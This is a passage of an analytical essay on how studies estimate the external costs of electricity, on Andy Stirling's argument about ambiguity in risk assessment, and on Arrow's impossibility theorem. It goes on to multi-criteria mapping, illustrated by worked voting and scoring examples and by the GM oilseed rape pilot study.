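The highest coal figure is nearly 17,000 times the lowest, and for nuclear power the factor is more than 200,000. The cheapest new power stations of the time produced electricity for 2.5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. On these figures, the harm from coal might be too small to matter, or it might cost about ten times as much as the electricity.

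### Where the spread comes from

ExternE, a European Commission research project, estimated the external cost of British coal power at 0.98 cents in 1995 and at between 4.06 and 33.01 cents in its 1999 studies. The estimate rose mainly because the 1999 studies included global warming and deaths from long-term exposure to air pollution, which the researchers had left out in 1995.

To include global warming, analysts then had to choose a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a harm for each year until it happens. At 3 per cent, £100 of damage a century from now counts as about £5 today, and at 1 per cent it counts as about £37. The central ExternE estimate for carbon dioxide was 1.73 cents at 3 per cent and 4.32 cents at 1 per cent. The full range, from 0.55 to 12.48 cents, was wider than the difference between most of the technologies.

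Researchers also valued deaths in different ways. Some gave every early death the same value. Others valued only the time lost, so an 80-year-old who died a few months early counted as a few months rather than a whole life. According to Sundqvist and Söderholm, switching to the second method cut the value placed on deaths from air pollution by a factor of up to 100.

The studies also differed in which stages of producing electricity they included. Of eight coal studies that Sundqvist and Söderholm compare, four considered only the power station, while the others added stages such as mining, transport and waste disposal. There is no obvious place to stop, since an analyst who counts the lorries that bring the coal might also be expected to count the ones that brought the bricks to build the plant.

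The hydropower studies produced very different estimates. Pearce and colleagues counted effects on health and global warming, and arrived at 0.09 cents. A 1993 Norwegian study included forests, fish, recreation and reindeer herding, among other things, and its estimates ranged from 2.68 to 26.26 cents. The rivers and methods also differed, so the choice of outcomes can't account for the whole gap.

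Specialists already knew this. In the foreword to *Studies of the Environmental Costs of Electricity* (1994), the US Office of Technology Assessment acknowledges that such work needs many assumptions and that people argue about them. But the spread has several causes, so Stirling oversimplifies when he puts all of it under "Ambiguity in Evidence" in his 2012 slides. Some of it reflects real differences, since an old plant emits more than a new one and smoke does more harm beside a city than beside a moor. Some of it is uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Some comes from disputes about what to count. The summary table does not separate these causes.

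### Whether the studies support almost any ranking

Stirling's claim that the studies are "equally authoritative" is hard to defend for all 63, because Sundqvist and Söderholm knew some of them only from secondary sources that did not explain the methods. Others used abatement costs, the costs of cleaning up pollution, to measure the damage it does. This assumes that lawmakers already require exactly the right amount of cleanup. The estimates can also be badly wrong. American analysts valued sulphur dioxide at $1,500 to $2,000 a ton, the cost of fitting filters, but companies soon found cheaper ways to cut emissions, and permits to emit a ton mostly sold for $100 to $200.

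A minister could reasonably give such studies less weight, or drop the older ones, many of which used this method. Sundqvist and Söderholm list about forty studies individually, and leaving out those that began before 1995 has mixed results:

| Technology | All listed studies (cents) | Studies from 1995 onwards (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.06 to 67.72 | 0.31 to 67.72 |
| Nuclear | 0.0003 to 64.45 | 0.0003 to 4.54 |
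| Wind | 0 to 0.88 | 0.001 to 0.88 |

Leaving out the older studies removes the highest figures for nuclear power, which date from the 1980s and early 1990s, but not the highest figure for coal, which comes from ExternE's 1999 Belgian study. The ranges for coal and wind still overlap, so a lobbyist could cite 0.31 cents for coal from an American study and 0.88 cents for wind from a Swiss one to claim that wind does more harm.

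The lobbyist would be comparing figures that rest on different assumptions. Comparing coal with wind within a single study is fairer, because one team chose the assumptions for both. In seven of the eight listed studies that give figures for both, the lowest coal figure is higher than the highest wind figure. The exception dates from 1982. In the 1999 ExternE results, even the lowest coal figure from any country, 0.84 cents in Sweden, is higher than the highest wind figure, 0.80 cents in Greece.

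Other rankings are less secure. In a German study of 1988, Olav Hohmeyer put nuclear power at 7.17 to 14.89 cents and fossil fuels at 2.37 to 6.53. ExternE's German researchers in 1999 put nuclear power at 0.08 to 1.45 cents and coal at 2.38 to 23.67. More than 80 per cent of Hohmeyer's lower nuclear figure came from a charge for using up natural resources and from public spending on research. Many economists would not call either an external cost. In Sweden, the 1999 range for hydropower, 7.83 to 18.54 cents, overlapped the range for coal.

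Stirling's claim therefore holds for nuclear power and hydropower, which can move most of the way up or down the list, but not for coal and wind. Sundqvist and Söderholm tentatively conclude that coal and oil do the most harm and that wind, solar and hydropower tend to do the least. They add that this order held in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences in method, national income and how much of the fuel's life cycle each study covered.

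Later research has not narrowed the ranges. *The hidden costs of energy and mobility* (Sovacool, Kim and Yang, 2021) collected 83 peer-reviewed studies of electricity from 1990 to 2019. At 2018 prices, their figures run from 0.019 to 157.9 cents for coal and from 0.007 to 42.1 cents for wind. The ranges overlap, but the median is 8.1 cents for coal and 0.2 cents for wind. Sovacool, Kim and Yang considered giving more weight to recent studies but decided against it, because people could dispute any basis for the weights. They warn that older studies probably overstate today's damage, since American power stations cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by 92 per cent after 1990.

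### A conflict of values or a lack of knowledge

Much ambiguity looks more like a conflict of values than a gap in knowledge. Two people may know the same facts and still disagree about whether to dam a river to prevent asthma. On that view, ambiguity is a political matter and doesn't belong in a table about the state of knowledge.

Stirling largely accepts the first part. In the 2012 article he says that no expertise can settle whether harm to children matters more than harm to adults, or harm to people more than harm to animals. But the formula requires a magnitude for every outcome, and the analyst cannot supply one without answering such questions. A minister who read in 1995 that British coal power did 0.98 cents of harm would have learned very little unless also told that the figure excluded global warming. What the number means depends partly on these value judgments, which is a good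 reason to keep them in the table.

People may also be unsure what they want. Economists often measure harm by asking how much people would pay to prevent it, which assumes they have a settled answer. Sundqvist and Söderholm doubt that they do for unfamiliar dangers such as global warming and radioactive waste. They also cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff, who argues that the same person can want one thing as a consumer and another as a citizen. For example, someone might enjoy cheap electricity but still vote to protect a river.

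A more practical reply to Stirling is that weights could combine all these concerns in one calculation. This can work for one person. Suppose she is choosing between a dam and a gas plant, and scores the harm from each from 0 to 10. The figures are invented.

| | Illness from air pollution | Damage to the river |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 1 | 6 |
| Gas plant | 8 | 1 |

If she cares equally about both kinds of harm, the dam scores an average of 3.5 and the gas plant 4.5, so she should choose the dam. She can also work out that she should switch to the gas plant if illness gets less than about 42 per cent of the weight, which she couldn't do knowing only that both harms matter.

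The ranking also depends on how the analyst divides the outcomes. If she replaces "damage to the river" with separate columns for fish, wildlife and recreation, each with the same scores as before, and again weights every column equally, the dam scores 4.75 and the gas plant 2.75. The gas plant is now the better choice, although neither project has changed. She can correct for this if she notices it, but a minister who sees only the final scores cannot. Her neighbour may also choose quite different weights, and Arrow's theorem addresses the separate problem of whether anyone can combine the two sets fairly.

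### Methods for ambiguity

In his slides and in *Nature*, Stirling recommends methods that show where people disagree and why. One is multi-criteria mapping, in which each person scores and weights the options separately. Another is the scenario workshop, where residents, officials and businesses discuss several possible futures for a place and say what they would want or fear in each. He also recommends public deliberation, in which people hear evidence and argue about it before giving an opinion.

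Q-method, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, looks for shared points of view. Each participant ranks a set of statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with a fixed number of places at each level. A real study might use several dozen statements, but five are enough to show how it works:

| Statement | Angler | Walker | Factory owner |
|---|---|---|---|
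| The river should stay as it is | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Cheap electricity matters most | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Local people should decide | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Climate change is urgent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The valley needs jobs | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The researcher then measures how closely each pair of people agree by calculating the correlation between their rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here the correlation is 0.8 for the angler and the walker, and −0.8 for the angler and the factory owner. With more people, a statistical technique called factor analysis sorts them into groups with similar rankings, and the researcher interviews them to find out what each group has in common. A group may include people who seem to have little in common, such as an engineer and a campaigner who always vote differently but rank the statements similarly.

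Q-method does not show how many people in the valley hold each view, because the participants are few and the researcher usually picks them for variety. The researcher also chooses the statements, so a concern that nobody wrote down will be missing from the results.

Deliberation can go further, since people may drop an objection or discover a new one as they talk. But Stirling warns in the 2012 article that organisers who press for a consensus can shut out dissent as effectively as a narrow risk assessment does. He would rather they set out the different options, as he also asks expert committees to do.

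## Arrow's impossibility theorem and the single risk verdict

Arrow's theorem, which dates from the early 1950s, shows that no rule can combine every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking and also meet a few mild conditions of fairness. If the people of a valley can't reach a consensus, a minister therefore can't count on a fair rule to combine their rankings. Stirling cited the theorem in 1998 and has since used it to argue that experts cannot give a single verdict under ambiguity.

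### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose a panel of three has to advise on a new power station. The engineer wants a reliable supply, the angler wants to save the river, and the doctor worries about smoke.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Dam (A) | Gas plant (B) | Wind farm (C) |
| Angler | Gas plant (B) | Wind farm (C) | Dam (A) |
| Doctor | Wind farm (C) | Dam (A) | Gas plant (B) |

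The engineer ranks the dam first, then the gas plant, then the wind farm. The angler's order is gas plant, wind farm, dam, and the doctor's is wind farm, dam, gas plant. The dam therefore beats the gas plant by two votes to one, and the gas plant beats the wind farm by the same margin. But the wind farm also beats the dam two to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this cycle in 1785. The cycle gives a lot of power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the panel first votes between the dam and the gas plant and then puts the winner against the wind farm, the wind farm wins. If the first vote is between the gas plant and the wind farm, the dam wins, and if it is between the wind farm and the dam, the gas plant wins.

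### Arrow's conditions

After Condorcet had found a fault in one rule, Arrow listed the conditions a good rule should meet and asked whether any rule could meet them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives these conditions in their modern form. With three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete, transitive group ranking while meeting weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship.

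"Every possible set" means that the rule must work whatever people prefer. There are 13 ways to rank three options if ties are allowed, so a panel of three people has 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible sets of rankings. A group ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options, with ties allowed. It is transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B ranks at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. Majority rule fails the transitivity condition because it can produce a cycle.

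Weak Pareto requires the group to rank one option above another whenever every member does. Non-dictatorship requires that no member's preferences always prevail.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Majority rule meets this condition, but the Borda count, a points system proposed by Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, does not. With three options, each person gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. In a larger panel, three engineers might rank the dam first, the gas plant second and the wind farm third, while two anglers rank the gas plant first, the wind farm second and the dam third.

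| | Dam | Gas plant | Wind farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points if the engineers rank the gas plant second | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Points if the engineers rank the wind farm second | 11 | 9 | 10 |

In the first row, the gas plant wins. In the second, the engineers have swapped their second and third choices, and the dam wins. The engineers still prefer the dam to the gas plant, and the anglers' ranking is unchanged, yet the group's order of the dam and the gas plant has reversed. Engineers who really prefer gas to wind could therefore get their dam by claiming to prefer wind to gas. When critics pointed out this weakness, Borda is supposed to have replied that his scheme was for honest people.

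Independence is also the condition that people most often want to drop. Someone who ranks several options between the dam and the gas plant may feel more strongly about the difference between the two than someone who ranks them next to each other, but a rule that satisfies independence cannot use that information.

### Why no rule can meet them all

Majority rule meets every condition when there are only two options, so the theorem applies only when there are three or more. One short proof uses the idea of a decisive set, a group of people whose shared preference between two options determines how the two are ranked, whatever everyone else prefers.

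1. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive for every pair.
2. Power over one pair spreads to the others. Suppose some people get their way on A over B even when everyone else prefers B. Let them rank the options ABC, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The group then puts A above B, and by weak Pareto it puts B above C, so by transitivity it puts A above C. The others could have held any view about A and C, and by independence no other views matter, so these people are decisive for A over C. Similar steps cover every other pair.
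3. A decisive set of two or more people always contains a smaller one. Divide the set into two parts. Let the first part rank the options ABC, the second BCA, and anyone outside the set CAB. Everyone in the decisive set prefers B to C, so the group does too. If the group also puts A above C, the first part has got its way against everyone else, and by step 2 it is decisive for every pair. If not, C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and the second part has got its way against everyone else.
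4. Since the group is finite, repeating step 3 eventually leaves a decisive set of one person, who is a dictator.

Step 3 uses the rankings of the engineer, the angler and the doctor. A rule has to break the cycle they form somewhere, and any break gives a smaller set of people power over everyone else.

### Stirling's argument from the theorem

Stirling usually states his argument in a sentence or two. Set out in full, it seems to have three premises:

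1. Under ambiguity, people can reasonably rank the options in different ways.
2. A single verdict on the options has to combine those rankings into one.
3. No rule can combine every possible set of rankings and meet Arrow's conditions.

Stirling has drawn conclusions of different strengths from these premises. In 2001 he wrote that a single definitive answer in risk assessment was meaningless even in principle. In his 2010 *Nature* piece, he starts from the more careful premise that nothing guarantees a unique policy answer, but goes on to call definitive science-based decisions "a fundamental contradiction in terms". In his 2012 article on bioscience, he claims only that no general form of analysis can guarantee a uniquely best answer across different cases, although he still thinks it misleading to say that science alone can settle such a decision.

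Although no rule for combining rankings always works, a verdict may still be possible for the rankings people actually hold. Similarly, no bus timetable suits every possible set of passengers, but one may suit everyone who actually takes the bus. To conclude that no verdict is ever possible, Stirling would need to show that people's actual rankings are ones for which the rules fail.

### Estimates of harm and preferences about harm

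Arrow's theorem is about preferences, but much of a risk assessment consists of estimates. If one toxicologist expects a pesticide to kill 40 people a year and another expects 200, they disagree about what will happen rather than what they want. At most one of them is right, and they can look for more evidence. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, a defence of value-neutral risk assessment, treats the choice of which risks to study and how to evaluate their consequences as a matter of values, but not the interpretation of the evidence, because its purpose is to make reliable predictions.

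The second premise is therefore false for a question such as which of two pesticides will kill more people, but true when the analyst has to compare different kinds of harm. To say whether a dam is worse than a gas plant, somebody has to decide how much a salmon run matters compared with a case of asthma, and people's preferences differ on this.

Experts can also run into a paradox when they vote on facts. Suppose three experts must judge whether a pesticide endangers fish, which it does only if it is toxic to fish and reaches the river.

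| | Toxic to fish? | Reaches the river? | Endangers fish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second expert | Yes | No | No |
| Third expert | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but a majority accepts each part of the case and a majority rejects the conclusion. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* similarly combines three experts' beliefs by majority vote. It reports that a limited search of government websites did not reveal how official panels count votes or weight their members' opinions. A minister could therefore receive a "yes" or a "no" from the same three experts, depending on which question the chair put to the vote, without knowing that the choice of question had affected the answer.

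This supports Stirling's case for reporting disagreement, but it is a different result from Arrow's, and further evidence, such as samples from the river, can remove the problem. A majority also deserves some trust on a question of fact. If each of three experts has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority has a 78 per cent chance. This reasoning is harder to apply to a vote on whether salmon matter more than asthma, because it is much harder to say what would make an answer right.

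### Panels that agree enough

Even when preferences conflict, they may still allow a clear group ranking. The energy cost studies, for instance, put coal above wind for harm with few exceptions, even though they disagree about nearly everything else. If three people each rank three options without ties, each has six possible rankings, so there are 216 possible combinations. Only 12 of them produce a majority cycle. Majority rule gives a clear group ranking in the other 204, including 36 of the 48 in which all three people have a different favourite. Longer lists of options make cycles more common, and real opinions are not spread evenly over the possibilities, so the 12 in 216 does not predict how often cycles occur in practice.

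Preferences are especially easy to combine if they are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. The ministry's choice between allowing a pesticide on all farmland, half of it or none may well fit this pattern. Suppose two advisers favour all, one favours half and two favour none. The advisers who favour all or none would rather have half than the opposite extreme, so half beats each of the other options by three votes to two. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of people and single-peaked preferences, majority rule always gives a proper ranking, with the middle person's favourite at the top.

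The panel choosing a power station cannot use this escape. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the options makes the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB single-peaked. When rankings are single-peaked, the middle option of three can't be anybody's last choice, but here each option is somebody's last choice.

Discussion may help, because it may lead people to see a problem as a matter of more or less of one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues as evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. So public deliberation, which Stirling recommends for exploring ambiguity, can also make a single verdict easier to reach. It is less likely to do so in a dispute like the one over GM crops, where one person cares about health, another about patents and a third about traditional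 food. Those concerns don't lie along one line, and neither do the concerns in most of Stirling's examples of ambiguity.

### Using the strength of preferences

Arrow's rules receive only rankings. They contain no information about whether the angler would be mildly annoyed by a dam or heartbroken. Arrow left this out deliberately, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If people can score the options on a shared scale, the cycle disappears:

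| | Dam | Gas plant | Wind farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Angler | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Doctor | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 18 |

Each person still ranks the options as before, but the wind farm now comes first, largely because the angler likes it nearly as much as the gas plant.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up scores. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles follow the usual axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. He proved that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, numbers that represent how strongly each person prefers one option to another. His proof does not determine what the weights should be.

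The totals depend heavily on the weights. If the engineer's scores count double, the totals become 26 for the dam, 20 for the gas plant and 18 for the wind farm. Doubling the scores doesn't misrepresent the engineer, who still prefers the dam over the gas plant by as much as the gas plant over the wind farm. Anyone who wants to rule out the doubling has to claim that one of the engineer's points is worth the same as one of the doctor's. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless the measurements can also be compared between people.

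Grades need less precision than scores. If the panel members call each option excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, the group can rank the options by their middle grades. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated to allow for grades. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not include the possibility of voters calling an option good or bad. But the panel members have to use the words in roughly the same way. If the angler calls a dam "terrible" and means what the doctor means by "poor", the group faces a problem much like Arrow's.

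Governments routinely make comparisons between people. A health service chooses a common scale when it values a year of healthy life equally for every patient, and an economist chooses one by adding up what people would pay to prevent a harm. The economist's scale gives more influence to the rich, who can pay more. Arrow's theorem does not rule out a single verdict once either scale is adopted. But choosing the scale is still a value judgement, and people who reject that judgement can reasonably reject the verdict too.

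### The same dispute among engineers

Engineers have argued since the 1990s about Arrow's theorem in design, where criteria take the place of people. A designer may rank several car bodies by weight, cost and strength, and then has to combine the three rankings into one. In 1996 George Hazelrigg applied the theorem to engineering design and concluded that popular methods could misrepresent what users want. One of these methods was Quality Function Deployment, which turns customers' wishes into design targets.

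In *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, Scott and Antonsson (1999) disagreed. They thought the theorem applied only indirectly to design, because many engineering methods compare degrees of preference explicitly. They also argued that engineering criteria are usually single-peaked, since designers nearly always want less of something, more of it, or an amount close to a target.

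Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, answers the second point with four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight | a | b | c | d |
| High power for its weight | c | b | d | a |
| Low cost | d | a | b | c |

Each criterion alone gives a simple ranking of the designs, but no single ranking fits all three criteria. Design a beats b on weight and cost, b beats d on weight and power, and d beats a on power and cost, which is Condorcet's cycle again.

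Maarten Franssen, a Dutch philosopher of technology, sided with Hazelrigg in 2005, arguing that the theorem applies fully both to a single designer with several criteria and to a team. Degrees of preference are usually measured by asking the designer how much of one quality she would give up for another. Franssen questioned this method because her answers depend on an overall ranking of designs, which the exercise was meant to produce.

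Other engineers were prepared to give up one of Arrow's conditions. Designers often compare options two at a time in charts, and *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* (Dym, Wood and Scott, 2002) shows that these charts give the same results as a Borda count and therefore violate independence. Dym and colleagues accept that the theoretical consequences are devastating but doubt that the practical ones are. This is reasonable for a design office, where the charts have often led to good designs and nobody has much reason to lie on one. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because a company could add a hopeless option to the list to move its own option up the ranking.

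The philosopher Susan Hurley made a different objection when she considered moral values as criteria. Unlike a person, who can change her mind, a criterion ranks a given set of options in only one way, so the rule for combining criteria doesn't have to cope with every possible ranking. Weight, for example, ranks four car bodies in only one way. This objection defeats the use of Arrow's theorem against a single assessment with fixed criteria, but a regulator who wants one formula for hundreds of future cases will still meet many combinations of rankings.

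Scott and Antonsson have the better argument for a single designer with an employer or a client, because someone has the authority to decide how much money a kilogram is worth, and the designer can then add up the scores. A regulator comparing a dam with a gas plant acts for thousands of people who would weigh harm to fish against asthma differently, and no experiment can determine whose weighting to use. Stirling's examples resemble the regulator's problem more than the designer's.

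### Which form of the argument survives

The weaker claim of 2012 is a theorem if "general form of analysis" means a rule that takes only rankings, accepts any set of them and has to meet Arrow's conditions. The claims of 2001 and 2010 are too strong, because a panel can give a single verdict without contradicting itself if its members all put the wind farm first or have agreed on a scale for comparing their scores.

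On a more charitable reading of the 2010 claim, Stirling may mean by "science-based" a decision that science determines without anyone's values. No choice between protecting a salmon run and preventing a case of asthma can be definitive in that sense. But this would be just as true if everybody in the valley agreed, because their agreement would still be about values, so Arrow's theorem adds nothing to the point.

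The theorem also matches his evidence less closely than he suggests. His energy studies show that many defensible methods give different answers, whereas Arrow proved that no method meets every condition. Gaertner describes the same mismatch in a debate about how scientists choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists who agree on criteria such as accuracy and simplicity can weigh them differently and so reach different conclusions. The philosopher Samir Okasha, who brought Arrow into that debate, remarked that Kuhn saw "an embarrassment of riches" where Arrow's result leaves nothing at all. The two ideas are connected, because anyone who wants an answer has to give up one of Arrow's conditions, and the answer can depend on which one. For the panel of three engineers and two anglers, majority rule chooses the dam and a Borda count with honest votes chooses the gas plant.

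The theorem applies equally to the public and to experts. Residents voting on the dam, the gas plant and the wind farm can produce the same cycle of majority preferences as a committee of professors. Inviting more people may bring in concerns that the professors had missed, which is a good reason to invite them, but it does not make the rankings easier to combine.

An adviser can still say definitely what follows from each choice. On the panel's scores, the wind farm comes first unless the engineer's points count for more than 1.2 times as much as everybody else's, in which case the dam comes first. The minister can then decide how much each person's preferences should count, and defend that decision in public. Multi-criteria mapping goes further by keeping each person's ranking separate, so there is no group ranking for Arrow's theorem to rule out.

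## Multi-criteria mapping as a method for ambiguity

Multi-criteria mapping is an interview method that Stirling devised in the late 1990s for disputes about what matters as well as about the facts. Each participant scores and weights a set of options. The researchers then compare the rankings without merging them.

*Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes the current procedure. A researcher and a participant sit side by side at a computer for about two hours, and the researcher usually types in the participant's judgements and the reasons for them.

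### An interview from start to finish

Every project has a goal that people on all sides can accept, such as reducing obesity. Suppose the goal here is to protect greenhouse tomatoes from insects. The research team lists core options, which every participant has to assess so that the results are comparable, and participants can add their own. Coburn and colleagues suggest starting with seven to nine options, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Option X is to release insects that eat the pests, and option Y is to spray a pesticide.

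The participant, a tomato grower, then names the criteria she would use to choose between them. The researcher should suggest criteria only if she is completely stuck, and then only in general terms. Most people can manage about twelve criteria before the scoring becomes exhausting. Each criterion applies to every option, so nobody can exempt a favourite from an awkward comparison. The grower chooses safety and cost.

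Scoring takes 60 to 90 minutes, longer than all the other steps. Higher scores mean better performance, so a cheap option scores high on cost. The grower cannot enter prices as scores, because a score has to express how much a difference in price matters to her. An extra £10,000 might ruin a small grower but barely affect a supermarket chain.

The participant gives each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion. She may need a range because she lacks information, because performance varies from place to place, or because the answer depends on an assumption that could reasonably go either way. For example, she might score the pesticide 30 for safety if workers spray it without gloves and 70 if they follow the instructions. The researcher writes these reasons beside the scores. Coburn and colleagues consider these notes at least as important as the scores. Wynne's point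 about farm workers and herbicides doesn't fit any cell in Stirling's matrix, but it fits easily into the notes.

| | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Option X, predatory insects | 60 to 90 | 20 to 40 |
| Option Y, pesticide | 30 to 70 | 70 to 90 |

Finally, the grower weights the criteria by importance, for instance by dividing 100 points among them. To weight safety against cost, she should compare the difference between the best and worst options on safety with the difference between the best and worst on cost. Asking only whether safety matters more than cost is too vague, because a large saving may matter more to her than a tiny gain in safety.

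### How the scores become ranks

The software multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Coburn and colleagues call this total a rank, although it is a quantity and not a place in an order. The calculation uses the pessimistic scores for the low end of an option's range and the optimistic scores for the high end. If the grower gives safety a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3, the ranks are:

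| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75 |
| Y | 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 | 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 76 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, so on these weights she has no clear favourite. Suppose her accountant agrees with all her scores but weights safety at 0.3 and cost at 0.7. X then ranks from 32 to 55 and Y from 58 to 84, so the pesticide is better even when its worst case is compared with the insects' best case. The grower and the accountant would learn that they disagree only about priorities, and that further toxicology might help her decide but is unlikely to change his mind.

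The ends of each range can be too extreme. The low end assumes that an option does badly on every criterion at once, but predatory insects might be expensive because the supplier tests them carefully for safety. A poor score on cost would then tend to go with a good score on safety, and X's true range would be narrower than 48 to 75.

If the ranks surprise the grower, she can change her weights and look again. Because participants could adjust the numbers until their favourite wins, the ranks are not independent evidence about which option is best. Coburn and colleagues do not try to prevent this, but the researcher tells participants that disliking the ranks is not a good enough reason to change a score, and privately notes when someone seems to be doing so anyway.

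Changing the weights still cannot lift the whole of X's range above Y's, because Y's best score beats X's worst on both safety and cost. If the grower wants the insects to rank clearly higher, she has to change a score and give a reason, which other people can then examine.

### Rescaling the scores

Participants can use any scale they like, even a different one for each criterion, so the software first converts all the scores on a criterion to a common scale from 0 to 1. It sets the lowest score that any option received to 0 and the highest to 1:

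rescaled score = (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

On safety, the lowest score is 30 and the highest is 90, so X's pessimistic score of 60 becomes 0.5. The software also divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so they add up to 1. With the grower's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, X now ranks from 0.35 to 0.79 and Y from 0.21 to 0.77. X is slightly ahead at both ends, whereas Y had the higher optimistic rank before rescaling.

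Because the lowest and highest scores depend on which options are in the list, adding an option can change how the others compare. Suppose the grower adds option Z, a banned chemical that scores 0 for safety and 50 for cost:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y only, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.79 | 0.21 to 0.77 |
| With Z added, same weights | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.84 |
| With Z added, weights 0.78 and 0.22 | 0.52 to 0.84 | 0.42 to 0.83 |

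Adding Z gives Y the higher optimistic rank, though nobody has learned anything new about X or Y. The Borda count has a similar weakness. The grower can correct this by reweighting her criteria. The gap between the best and worst safety scores has grown from 60 points to 90, so if her values have not changed, the weight of safety relative to cost should increase by half. With these new weights, shown in the last row, X again has the higher optimistic and pessimistic ranks. The procedure allows this correction, but somebody has to notice that it is needed.

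After the interviews, the researchers group participants with similar views into "perspectives" and measure how much the members of each group disagree. The manual's glossary defines ambiguity as the distance between the lowest pessimistic and the highest optimistic rank that anyone in the group gives an option. On the original scores, the grower ranks X from 48 to 75 and the accountant from 32 to 55, so the ambiguity is 75 − 32 = 43.

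The equations in the manual's annex give a different figure, the average optimistic result minus the average pessimistic one, which here is 65 − 40 = 25. This is also the average width of the two people's own ranges, 27 and 23, so it measures how unsure they are individually. It would stay the same if they disagreed far more about X, as long as each person's range kept its width. The glossary's measure responds to disagreement, but it also grows when one person is very unsure.

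### The oilseed rape pilot

Stirling first tried the method in 1998 and 1999, during a fierce public argument in Britain about GM food. He worked with Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, an organisation concerned about genetic modification. The food company Unilever funded the study, in consultation with Green Alliance and other environmental and consumer groups (Stirling and Mayer 1999, *Rethinking risk*, title page). Having a sponsor and a co-author from different sides of the dispute between the food industry and its critics gave some protection against a one-sided design.

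In a study of GM oilseed rape, Stirling and Mayer interviewed 12 leading figures from government, scientific committees, universities, GM companies and campaign groups. Each participant assessed six core options: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three different policy frameworks. The participants added 18 more options and defined 117 criteria, or about ten each. Official procedures for approving GM crops did not cover any participant's full list of criteria, even for the people from government and industry. Stirling and Mayer (2001) also argue in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* that existing regulation neglects many possible forms of impact.

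Participants with very different views ranked organic farming clearly above the GM options on environmental criteria. It also tended to rank highest when they combined all their criteria, though they disagreed more about this. A regulator who asks only whether a GM crop is acceptable could not have discovered this, because that question leaves out organic farming.

The government of the day preferred voluntary controls on GM crops to statutory ones. Only its own advisers ranked voluntary controls higher.

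Stirling and Mayer also found that most of the disagreement between perspectives came from participants' choices about which issues to include, how to define them, and how to measure an option's performance. Different weights and different views of the technical uncertainties explained less of it. If that is right, a survey asking the public to weigh the environment against the price of food would have missed most of the dispute.

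The result fits Stirling's account of ambiguity, but the design made it likely. People who are free to invent their own criteria will almost certainly invent different ones. If Stirling and Mayer had given everybody the same criteria, the participants could have disagreed only about scores and weights. A fairer test would give some participants fixed criteria, let others choose their own, and compare how much the rankings varied within each group.

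Some of the ranges overlapped in ways one would not expect from the public argument. One participant from the biotechnology industry ranked organic farming as high as any GM option. An opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM options at their best might do as well as some other kinds of farming at their worst. Participants on all sides also favoured supporting a mixture of options rather than just one.

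Stirling and Mayer labelled their 12 participants A to L, but the published chart has panels for only ten of them. Participants G and H are missing, and no explanation accompanies the chart. Because the chart leaves out a sixth of the participants, its patterns may not hold for everyone who took part.

### Later mapping studies

Several later projects widened the range of participants. A team at University College London asked what the health service should do about the shortage of kidneys for transplant. The University of Sussex's *Case studies* page describes how four citizens' panels in Camden, each made up of 12 people with no prior knowledge of the subject, worked through the mapping process over a few weeks while experts did the same. Opinions varied widely, but some policies came out clearly preferable to others.

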